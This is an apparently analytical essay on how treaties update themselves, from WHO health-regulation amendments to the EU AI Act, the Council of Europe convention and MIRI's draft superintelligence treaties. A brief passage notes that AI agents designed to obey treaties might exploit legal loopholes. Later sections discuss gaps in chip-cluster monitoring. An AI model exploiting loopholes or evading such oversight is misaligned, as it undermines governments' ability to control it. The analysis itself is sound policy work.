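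## Health regulations that shortened their own amendment period

Under CITES and the Stockholm Convention, a state can opt out of a single listing. WHO's constitution similarly lets its members opt out of entire regulations. The best known of these, the International Health Regulations of 2005, require 197 Parties to detect and report outbreaks. They also limit the health measures that Parties may apply to travellers and goods.

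In 2022 governments shortened the time before an amendment to the health regulations takes effect. This change took two years to become binding, and four states rejected it and kept the old periods.

### Articles 21 and 22 of the WHO constitution

Article 21 lets the World Health Assembly, where every WHO member has a vote, adopt regulations on five subjects: quarantine and other measures against the international spread of disease, the naming of diseases and causes of death, diagnostic standards, standards for medicines in international trade, and the advertising and labelling of those medicines. An East German law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), reprints the article's English text.

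Under Article 22, the regulations come into force for all members without ratification once members have received notice, except for those that reject them or enter reservations within the period stated in the notice. Unlike objections in shipping, rejections cannot block the regulations for other members. The Assembly first used this power against the spread of disease in 1951, and rewrote the rules in 2005 after the 2003 SARS outbreak.

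Amendments to the health regulations follow the same system. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) includes the current text, which sets out these steps:

1. A Party or WHO's Director-General proposes an amendment, and the Director-General sends it to all Parties at least four months before the Assembly meets.
2. The Assembly adopts the amendment, and the Director-General notifies the Parties.
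3. The Parties have 10 months from the notice to reject the amendment or enter a reservation. A late rejection has no effect.
4. The amendment enters into force 12 months after the notice for every Party that has not opted out.

The minimum from circulation to entry into force is therefore about 16 months, compared with 22 under MARPOL and 24 under SOLAS. A Party that cannot change its laws in time can declare this during the 10 months, and then has up to a year after entry into force to complete the changes.

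Rejecting a whole amendment is simpler than entering a reservation, so a government that dislikes a single clause may prefer to reject everything. A state can reject the whole amendment without giving a reason, and other Parties cannot challenge the decision. Rejecting only part of it counts as a reservation, and the other Parties have three months to object. If at least one-third of them object and the state does not withdraw the reservation, the Assembly can refuse it by majority vote as incompatible with the purpose of the regulations. The amendment then does not bind that state until it withdraws the reservation.

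A state can withdraw its rejection of an amendment at any time by writing to the Director-General. If the amendment is already in force for others, it binds that state from the day the letter arrives.

### The shorter periods had to wait under the longer ones

The United States started the 2022 round of changes by proposing amendments, which the Director-General sent to all Parties on 20 January 2022 (WHO, 2022). On 28 May the Assembly adopted amendments that cut the period for rejecting future amendments from 18 months to 10, and the period before they enter into force from 24 months to 12. The longer periods still apply to entirely new regulations.

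The amendments that shortened the timetable were themselves subject to the old, longer one. According to the Director-General's notice, reproduced by the Government of Canada, Parties had until 1 December 2023 to reject them. They entered into force on 31 May 2024, and the next day the Assembly adopted the first amendments that would follow the shorter timetable.

The four states that rejected the change were Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia, according to *Update from the World Health Organization* by WHO officials Shideed and Barragán Montes. Until they withdraw their rejections, these states have 18 months to decide on every later amendment and 24 months before it binds them. The regulations now have two timetables because governments could opt out of a change to the procedure.

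| | 2022 amendments | 2024 amendments, most Parties | 2024 amendments, the four states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 28 May 2022 | 1 June 2024 | 1 June 2024 |
| Notice | 31 May 2022 | 19 September 2024 | 19 September 2024 |
| Last day to reject | 1 December 2023 | 19 July 2025 | 19 March 2026 |
| Entry into force | 31 May 2024 | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2026 |
| Time from adoption to entry into force | 24 months | 15½ months | 27½ months |

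New Zealand rejected the shorter amendment period in November 2023 because its new government wanted time to consider it. The coalition agreement had promised a "reservation", but officials advised that a partial opt-out would not work for a change to deadlines (New Zealand Ministry of Health, 2024). They also told ministers that New Zealand would very likely be the only country to opt out. WHO had not told the officials of any others, but three other states also rejected the change.

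The Dutch government rejected the amendments for a different reason, which was that its parliament had not yet decided on them. Dutch law also allows tacit acceptance. Parliament approves a treaty by staying silent for 30 days, unless one-fifth of the members of either chamber ask for a full vote, and enough members did so in 2023. The government told the Senate that rejecting the amendments in the meantime removed all time pressure, because a rejection can be withdrawn at any time, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het tweede verslag* (2026). The lower house approved the amendments on 13 January 2026, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming Goedkeuring aangenomen wijzigingen van de Internationale Gezondheidsregeling* (2026). The Senate was still asking questions in June, four years after the Assembly had adopted them.

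The Dutch government in effect used the opt-out to turn tacit acceptance back into ratification. This protects a parliament's right to vote without delaying other states, but if many governments did the same, the shorter periods would save little time.

### The 2024 amendments and the American rejection

The 2024 amendments were more substantial. They created a category of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for the most serious outbreaks. They required each Party to name a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. They also set up a committee of all Parties and a mechanism to coordinate funding for poorer countries' health systems.

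WHO sent the notice 110 days after adoption, compared with three days in 2022. The Assembly had asked it to check first that the six language versions matched, and ten Parties sent comments. The delay used up about 30% of the year saved by the shorter timetable. Even so, the amendments took effect for most Parties in 15½ months, slightly less than the minimum for a MARPOL amendment.

The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. The Assembly had adopted them by consensus a year earlier, during the Biden administration. In HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio objected that the amended regulations would give WHO "the ability to order global lockdowns" and travel restrictions. President Trump had already decided to leave WHO,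 but according to the statement, the amendments would still bind the country unless it rejected them in time. Because the United States had accepted the 2022 change, his administration had until July 2025 to decide, instead of March 2026 under the old rules.

Shideed and Barragán Montes list eight other states that were bound by the 2022 change but not by the 2024 amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Israel, Italy and the Philippines. Their list dates from December 2025 or later, and any of these states may have withdrawn its rejection since then.

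Two of the four states on the longer timetable, Slovakia and New Zealand, rejected the 2024 amendments. Slovakia's government decided to reject them on 11 March 2026, eight days before its deadline, citing doubts about human rights and the constitution. According to TASR's *Slovak Government Backs Rejection of IHR Revision* (2026), it had also considered a reservation and a declaration that would have postponed the amendments by a year. Third World Network (2026), a group that follows WHO negotiations, counts 11 rejections and two reservations. The 11 rejections would match the nine states on WHO's list plus Slovakia and New Zealand. Eight states declared that they needed more time to adjust their laws.

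The amendments became binding on 19 September 2026 for any of the four states that had not opted out by March. The Netherlands may be among those bound. The Dutch government's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2026) records that senators asked in April why the government had not rejected the 2024 amendments.

### Sovereignty and the right to reject

New Zealand's foreign minister, Winston Peters, made the same objection as the American government. According to Chris Lynch Media's *Government rejects WHO pandemic rule changes*, he said decisions about New Zealanders' health "should be made from Wellington, not Geneva".

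The text does not support the claim about lockdowns. It defines WHO's temporary and standing recommendations as "non-binding advice", and the new committee of Parties can only assist governments, not punish them. WHO's Director-General decides whether an outbreak counts as a pandemic emergency, and the affected country's government cannot veto that decision. But other states do not have to close their borders or follow any other WHO recommendation in response.

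The amendments do contain some binding duties, such as naming the national authority and, within the limits of national law and available resources, maintaining or increasing health funding. The usual reply to the sovereignty objection to these duties is that every state can reject them. The American rejection is good evidence for that reply, because the government that had joined the consensus in 2024 lost an election and its successor avoided the amendments by sending a notice.

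However, the right to reject amendments belongs to governments, and a parliament may have no say in its use. In a debate ten days before the deadline, a member of the Austrian parliament complained that ministers were about to accept far-reaching obligations by not objecting, without public or parliamentary discussion (Austrian Parliament, 2025). Austria ultimately stayed out. Critics of early application raise a similar problem, but under the health regulations a government can bind its country without signing anything.

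Ministers can also reject an amendment without much scrutiny. *NZ’s rejection of new WHO pandemic rules makes 'no real sense'* (McLennan, 2026) reports that Peters and the health minister, Simeon Brown, made the decision without cabinet approval and gave different reasons for it. Brown said that New Zealand had not completed the necessary domestic steps, but it had kept the 18-month period to allow time for them. The extra eight months therefore did not produce the intended review.

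The United Kingdom reviewed the amendments across its departments within the 10 months and accepted all of them, according to UK Parliament. Germany needed longer because it had to pass a law approving them. The Bundesrat's *Gesetz zu den Änderungen vom 1. Juni 2024 der Internationalen Gesundheitsvorschriften (2005)* (2025) shows that the upper house consented on 19 December 2025, 15 months after the notice, which was too late for the new period but would have met the old one. Ten months seems workable for a review by officials but tight for a vote in parliament.

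### The Pandemic Agreement, which needs ratification

The same Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, 11 months after the amendments. South Centre (2025), an organization of developing countries, explains that the Assembly used Article 19 of the WHO constitution, under which states must ratify an agreement before it binds them.

No state can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Negotiators did not finish the annex in time for the May 2026 Assembly, which gave them until May 2027 or a special session in 2026 (WHO, 2026). In June, WHO and Brazil appealed to world leaders to help complete the work.

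A week of talks in September ended without consensus. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that governments still disagreed about which pathogens to cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and how an advisory group should report. Some delegations saw no reason to hurry because so much was at stake. One of the agreement's architects took the opposite view that month in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). In November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target.

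If governments meet the deadline, the agreement will open for signature about two years after adoption, and countries cannot begin ratifying it until then. The 2024 amendments, by comparison, were in force for most Parties 15½ months after adoption. The agreement's delay so far arose because governments adopted the main text before settling its hardest part, not because of ratification.

Article 21 might not have been available for the whole agreement anyway. The agreement covers research, technology transfer, local production and supply chains, which do not fit well within the five subjects on which the Assembly can adopt regulations. These limits are not strict, though, because the 2024 amendments added provisions on funding and access to medicines.

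### What it costs to stay out

After September 2025, three versions of the health regulations were in force at once. WHO counted 184 Parties under the full text, nine under the 2022 version and four under the version before that. About 87% of pairs of Parties shared the newest rules, compared with 45% for the nuclear amendment when it took effect. Because silence counted as acceptance, these figures are weak evidence of how many governments support the amendments or are ready to apply them.

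A state loses little by rejecting an amendment. The regulations have no equivalent of the SOLAS rule on ships' certificates or the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, which may be one reason opt-outs are more common under them than in shipping. Slovak medical institutions warned that rejection could reduce their country's access to information, medicines and vaccines, according to TASR's *Medical Institutions Warn of Risks Arising from Rejection of IHR Revision*. No pandemic has tested that prediction yet.

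The American rejection matters more to other countries because the United States has such a large economy and drug industry. The United States must still report outbreaks under the older text, so it remains one of the most important members of the warning system. Other countries lose an American commitment to cooperate on funding and access to medicines, but that commitment would have been weak. The new funding mechanism relies on voluntary contributions, so the United States could have accepted every amendment without paying anything into it.

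## How AI agreements and drafts provide for updates

The 2024 health amendments bound most governments 15½ months after adoption, which is quick for a treaty. An AI agreement could need some changes sooner than that. Five parts of it might go out of date:

- compute thresholds, which are limits set by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model;
- definitions, such as what counts as an AI chip or a training run;
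- lists of restricted activities, such as certain kinds of research;
- inspection methods;
- the duties themselves, if governments find that they need wholly new ones.

A new duty is the hardest change to make quickly, because no parliament has approved it. The other changes adjust duties that governments have already accepted, much as adding a chemical to the Chemical Weapons Convention's Schedules does.

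### What a two-year wait does to a compute limit

The most detailed draft agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The draft cites a historical trend in which better training methods have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year.

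At that rate, a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would weaken quickly. Two years after governments agreed on it, developers could use 10^24 FLOP to train a model that would have needed 9 × 10^24 at the start. After 30 months, the default wait for a SOLAS amendment, they could train one that would have needed almost 16 × 10^24.

The trend is an average from research published in 2024, and a single invention can bring a larger gain. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress. MIRI's draft would also restrict the research that produces such gains, so a well-enforced agreement should need fewer updates. But if some of that research continued despite the restrictions, the limit would have to fall.

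Finke (July 2026) estimates in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that American AI models lead Chinese ones by around seven months. Hardware can change within months too. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. A state outside an agreement could therefore finish a gigawatt-scale site long before a two-year amendment took effect.

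A treaty's definitions may also leave loopholes. Scher and colleagues warn that a treaty covering only machine learning could encourage researchers to develop other kinds of AI. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on designing AI agents to obey treaties, says the agents themselves might exploit legal loopholes, whether or not a government told them to.

### The Council of Europe's convention

Only one international AI instrument is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies the others, such as the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, as soft law. Governments can revise soft law without ratification because it isn't legally binding.

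The treaty is a Council of Europe framework convention on AI and its effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Under Article 28 of the treaty, the Council's Committee of Ministers must approve an amendment, and then every Party must accept it. The amendment enters into force 30 days after the last acceptance. In Bélanger and Morin's terms this is a Hard Veto, and a single busy parliament could hold up a change for years.

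The convention is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification. The Council of Europe (2026) announced this ratification, by the European Union, on 15 May 2026, 20 months after the convention opened for signature. Since the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, three members still have to ratify, along with one more member or other signatory. Even if all four had ratified in the first days of December 2026, a three-month waiting period would have delayed entry into force until 1 April 2027.

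The convention's strict amendment rule does less harm than it would in a treaty with numerical limits. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, describes the convention as flexible, technology-neutral and based on principles. In the drafters' 2021 consultation of more than 200 participants, some worried that rigid rules could not keep pace with technology. Many EU governments and the United States later preferred a less prescriptive text that more states could join. The final text contains little that could go out of date, but it also requires less of states. Hoxtell expects its exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity to limit its effect.

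Updates will mostly happen in domestic law. When it ratified the convention, the EU declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private companies through its AI Act, which it can change without asking the other Parties.

### How the EU can change its 10^25 FLOP threshold

The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Chapter V* presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must change this threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms or hardware improve.

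It does this through a delegated act, a regulation that the Commission adopts under a power that the EU's legislators have given it. The EU AI Act's *Chapter XI* sets out the steps:

1. The Commission consults experts chosen by each member state.
2. It adopts the act and immediately notifies the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, where national ministers sit.
3. The Parliament and the ministers each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by three more.
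4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. This can happen earlier if both say that they will not object.

A new threshold could take effect within three to six months of adoption, or sooner if everyone cooperated. Before adoption, the Commission would need time to gather evidence and consult.

As in the shipping conventions, the change goes ahead if there is no objection, but an objection from either the Parliament or the ministers stops it. Under the EU's founding treaties, an objection needs a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments, so no single government has a veto.

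The legislators also keep control of the power itself. It runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the ministers object. Either can revoke it at any time, although delegated acts already in force remain valid. Few of the treaty procedures in other fields give an elected parliament comparable control.

The Commission can use this power only for the parts of the act that the legislators listed. Other changes need ordinary legislation, which the Parliament and the ministers must both approve. They used this process to pass the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) on 8 July 2026, which simplifies how the act is carried out. The amended act gives the Commission two more delegated powers, which began on 27 July.

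The European Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk class because of its capabilities or impact, even if the model falls below an outdated threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A treaty could likewise combine a numerical threshold with a broader test, as the Chemical Weapons Convention combines its Schedules with the general-purpose criterion.

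Much of the rest would not carry over to a treaty. EU regulations apply directly to companies in every member state, whereas most treaty changes need domestic implementation. The EU has a directly elected parliament that can object and courts that can review what the Commission does. Its members accepted majority decisions as part of a much wider union, which neither the United States nor China has done. Crossing the EU threshold also brings additional duties rather than a ban on training, so governments have less to lose if the Commission sets it badly.

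### MIRI's first draft and the 30-day emergency change

MIRI's drafts would ban training above a threshold, which makes the power to change that threshold far more important. The earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require developers to report runs above 10^22 FLOP. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

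A new agency would run the treaty. Article III allows the agency's Director-General to change three things immediately if waiting would pose a security risk: the training thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that the agency monitors, and the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the agency's Executive Council approves it.

The Council would have 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and the other ten would be elected for two-year terms. Members would try to reach consensus, but if they had not done so after 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting would decide. Eight votes could confirm a new limit if all 15 members voted, and six could if only the minimum of ten attended and all of them voted. The permanent members would have no veto, so the Council could tighten the rules even if both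 the United States and China objected.

Under MIRI's draft, one official's decision would apply the same day, and governments would review it afterwards. This is faster than almost any procedure governments now use. ICAO's power bank rule also applied on the day of the decision, but a council of governments had approved it first.

Article III of the draft does not specify whether the Director-General can reissue a change after it lapses. Being able to do so would turn a 30-day power into a lasting one. The draft also does not protect a training run that was legal when it began. A government that discovers a run above the limit must halt it, so an emergency change could stop a project halfway through.

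The book draft also treats silence as approval, to protect developers from a slow agency. A reported run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP is approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the period any number of times.

### The conflict inside Article XIV

The Council can change technical definitions and inspection methods by majority vote. New duties, changes to an article's purpose and changes to voting procedures need an amendment under Article XIV. One-third of the Parties must first agree to consider the amendment.

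Under paragraph 4, an amendment to the main text is ratified only once all Parties have accepted it, with no negative votes. Under paragraph 5, however, a proposal that the Council recommends counts as approved unless a Party rejects it within 90 days. The draft does not explain how the paragraphs fit together.

Paragraph 5 can be read as defining acceptance. On that reading, if the Council recommends an amendment and no Party responds within 90 days, the amendment would count as unanimously accepted. A state could then acquire an entirely new duty in three months without a vote in its parliament.

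Paragraph 5 may instead cover only technical changes. This would match the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose 90-day rule is part of a simplified procedure for such changes. But the Council can already make technical changes by majority under Article III, so paragraph 5 would add little. Amendments to the main text would then require every Party to actively accept them, which could take longer than the 11 years the nuclear amendment took to reach two-thirds.

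Either way, one Party could block an amendment, because Article XIV has no second stage like the conference that decides disputed changes to the chemical weapons Schedules. A drafter could fix the problem by stating which changes each paragraph covers and what happens after an objection.

### The later draft gives the decision to Washington and Beijing

MIRI's November 2025 draft, by Scher and colleagues, drops the 90-day rule and the 15-member Council. The Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others. It would make its own decisions by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's technical agency. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) describes the same arrangement.

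| Change | Book draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits, size of monitored clusters, restricted research | Director-General for 30 days, then a Council majority | Director-General for 30 days, then approval by the United States and China |
| Other definitions and inspection methods | Council majority | The technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
| New duties and voting rules | All Parties, with an unclear 90-day rule | Agreement between the United States and China |
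| Approval of medium-sized training runs | Silence for 30 days counts as approval | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |

Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is easiest to adapt when few Parties must agree to a change. They also think consensus protects against short-term pressure to relax the limits. Requiring consensus also makes the limits harder to tighten. If the Director-General lowered a threshold and China refused to confirm the change, the old limit would return within 30 days.

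It might return sooner, because any Council member can veto the technical body's decisions and the draft makes no exception for emergencies. It is also unclear what happens if Council members don't respond. Under the revision article, the technical body's changes to definitions stand unless a Council member vetoes them, but an emergency change lapses without active approval.

The amendment rule is more radical than the emergency power because an amendment takes effect, apparently for every Party, once the United States and China agree. Other governments can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol also binds Parties that oppose it, but all Parties can take part in deciding on it, and it cannot add new kinds of duties.

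A government that disliked an amendment could withdraw, but only with 12 months' notice and after giving up or disabling its larger chip clusters. It could still face sanctions or even military action if it tried to develop superintelligence. Few governments would give up so much control without a large benefit. The rule could also meet objections in the United States, since an American official could agree to new treaty duties without the Senate. The D.C. Circuit raised a similar concern about much smaller decisions under the Montreal Protocol.

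### Rules for loosening a limit

MIRI designed the emergency change mainly for tightening the rules, since the Director-General can use it only when inaction is dangerous. Finke looks at how governments would later raise a compute limit. He surveyed eight arms control and environmental regimes and found that none had specific criteria for ending its treaty once the treaty had achieved its purpose.

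His proposal assumes an agreement among the NATO states and China:

- The compute limit applies for five years.
- During that time, a new organization proposes conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption.
- The Parties must agree to the conditions. If they cannot, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.
- A Party can withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

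The organization cannot raise the limit by itself. Finke expects some governments to worry more about AI than others and wants to avoid conditions that are too lax or too strict. If unanimity seems unlikely, he suggests naming a smaller group of Parties whose agreement would be enough.

He chose a four-month withdrawal period because the fastest frontier data centre took roughly that long to build. If a state outside the agreement started catching up, the Parties could leave in time to stay ahead. A slow update procedure would be a poor match for such a short period, because a government that could withdraw in four months would have little reason to wait two years for an amendment.

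Together, the proposals suggest using different procedures for tightening and loosening limits. There is a case for letting officials tighten limits quickly but requiring governments to agree before loosening them, because a limit that is too loose might allow a disaster, while one that is too strict mainly delays benefits. That case depends on accepting the risks MIRI describes. A government that cared more about growth or military advantage would consider the procedure biased against it.

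### A framework convention or a body like ICAO

Governments could also agree on general aims in a framework convention and add specific duties in later treaties, called protocols, as they did to protect the ozone layer. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, consider a framework convention possibly the most tractable option for AI. They want a hybrid that covers a wide range of issues but includes firm duties from the start wherever states already agree. Without those duties, they warn, it could prove as ineffective as many earlier framework conventions.

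A framework convention does not by itself make updates quick. A protocol normally needs its own ratifications, so governments would have to write an adjustment clause or tacit acceptance into it. Finke sees a further problem with copying the ozone model. The 1985 ozone convention required no cuts in emissions, and ozone loss was slow enough for governments to add them later. He would set the limits on AI first and postpone only the decision on when to relax them.

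An ICAO-style body could change standards more often. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization, based partly on ICAO, that would certify whether countries' regulation met international standards. Other countries could then restrict trade with those that failed. But ICAO lets members opt out of a standard by reporting that their own rules differ, and a compute limit would fail if one of the two leading AI powers did this.

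Villalobos and Maas complain that many proposals for AI institutions rely on loose analogies and skip the details of treaty design. The ICAO comparison is open to that criticism unless its supporters specify which standards would allow differences.

### The case for delegation, and who would accept it

Governments will have to set the first limits without knowing the right numbers, which is the best argument for letting a technical body change them. Scher and colleagues call their own figures guesses. Hoxtell describes the underlying problem, the Collingridge dilemma: regulators who act early do not yet understand a technology's effects, but if they wait, it may become too entrenched to control. Acting early is safer if mistakes are easy to correct.

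Parliaments could also restrict this delegation by approving both the duty and a permitted range for its numerical limit. Officials could then lower a training limit to 10^23 FLOP, for example, but no further. None of the MIRI drafts sets such a range.

The major powers are the main obstacle, because they have usually kept vetoes over treaty changes. MIRI's shift from a 15-member Council to one made up of the United States and China follows that pattern. The book draft is better at keeping a tighter limit in place, because neither country could block it alone. But Finke points out that, unless governments can switch off each other's chips, the main penalty for breaking an agreement would be damage to a country's reputation. China or the United States could ignore a new limit that a majority had formally imposed on it. A veto would slow some changes, but those that passed would at least have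 the support of the two countries that matter most.

### Secret evidence

Every government can read the scientific assessments behind an adjustment to the ozone treaty, but the evidence for an urgent AI limit might come from tests on a company's unreleased model. Under the November 2025 draft, the technical body may give the Parties a summary of such tests, but it keeps the details secret unless the Director-General decides that sharing them may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction.

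The details could help someone copy a dangerous model or expose trade secrets, so there are good reasons to keep them secret. But the same draft requires the technical body to pass everything it learns about compliance to the United States and China. Other Parties could have to close a project over evidence that only the two most powerful Parties had seen.

Under the book draft, Council members from 15 countries might have to vote after a day of discussion. Giving all of them the full results would increase the risk of leaks, but without the results they would have to trust the Director-General.

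A treaty could lower that risk by letting a small group of experts with security clearances from several countries examine the evidence and report whether it supports the change. Slower decisions could draw on public science. For example, an agreement could require the technical body to consult the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025, before making a temporary change permanent.

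### Pressure from companies and other interested groups

A body that can change a threshold makes decisions worth a great deal of money. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet the conditions for relaxing a limit, whether or not this serves the conditions' purpose. Others might try to keep the limit after it was no longer needed. For example, if the condition were a period without serious AI incidents, someone could cause an incident to prevent relaxation. If the limit had a fixed expiry date, lobbyists could time their efforts to it.

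The small number of experts makes it harder for the agency to be independent. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research. The agency would probably have to recruit some of its staff from the companies it regulated, and some of those recruits would expect to return.

Capture could also lead to excessive restrictions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that overzealous officials might impose restrictions with little or no benefit, and give this as a reason for careful review. The 30-day limit helps because a mistaken change ends unless governments approve it. Finke similarly rejects leaving the whole decision to experts, because an expert council might weigh unemployment against catastrophe differently from the governments it served, and governments might refuse to join if it could overrule them.

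### Changes faster than companies and inspectors can follow

Some emergency changes would be easy to carry out. A company can stop a training run in a monitored data centre within a day, much as airlines could stop accepting battery cargo.

Changing the size at which chip clusters must be monitored would be much harder. Both MIRI drafts require owners to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Owners have 120 days to comply after the agreement begins. If the Director-General lowered the cluster limit in an emergency, the change would lapse after 30 days unless confirmed, before many owners could have moved their chips.

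The training limit and the cluster limit also depend on each other. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, used efficiently, would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If the Director-General cut the training limit to 10^23, the same unmonitored chips could reach it in about 73 days. Restoring the two-year margin would require monitoring anyone with two such chips.

Inspectors could not do that. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Controls built into the chips might eventually be necessary, but they estimate that secure versions would take another two to five years to develop. Adding them to existing chips could take one or two years more.
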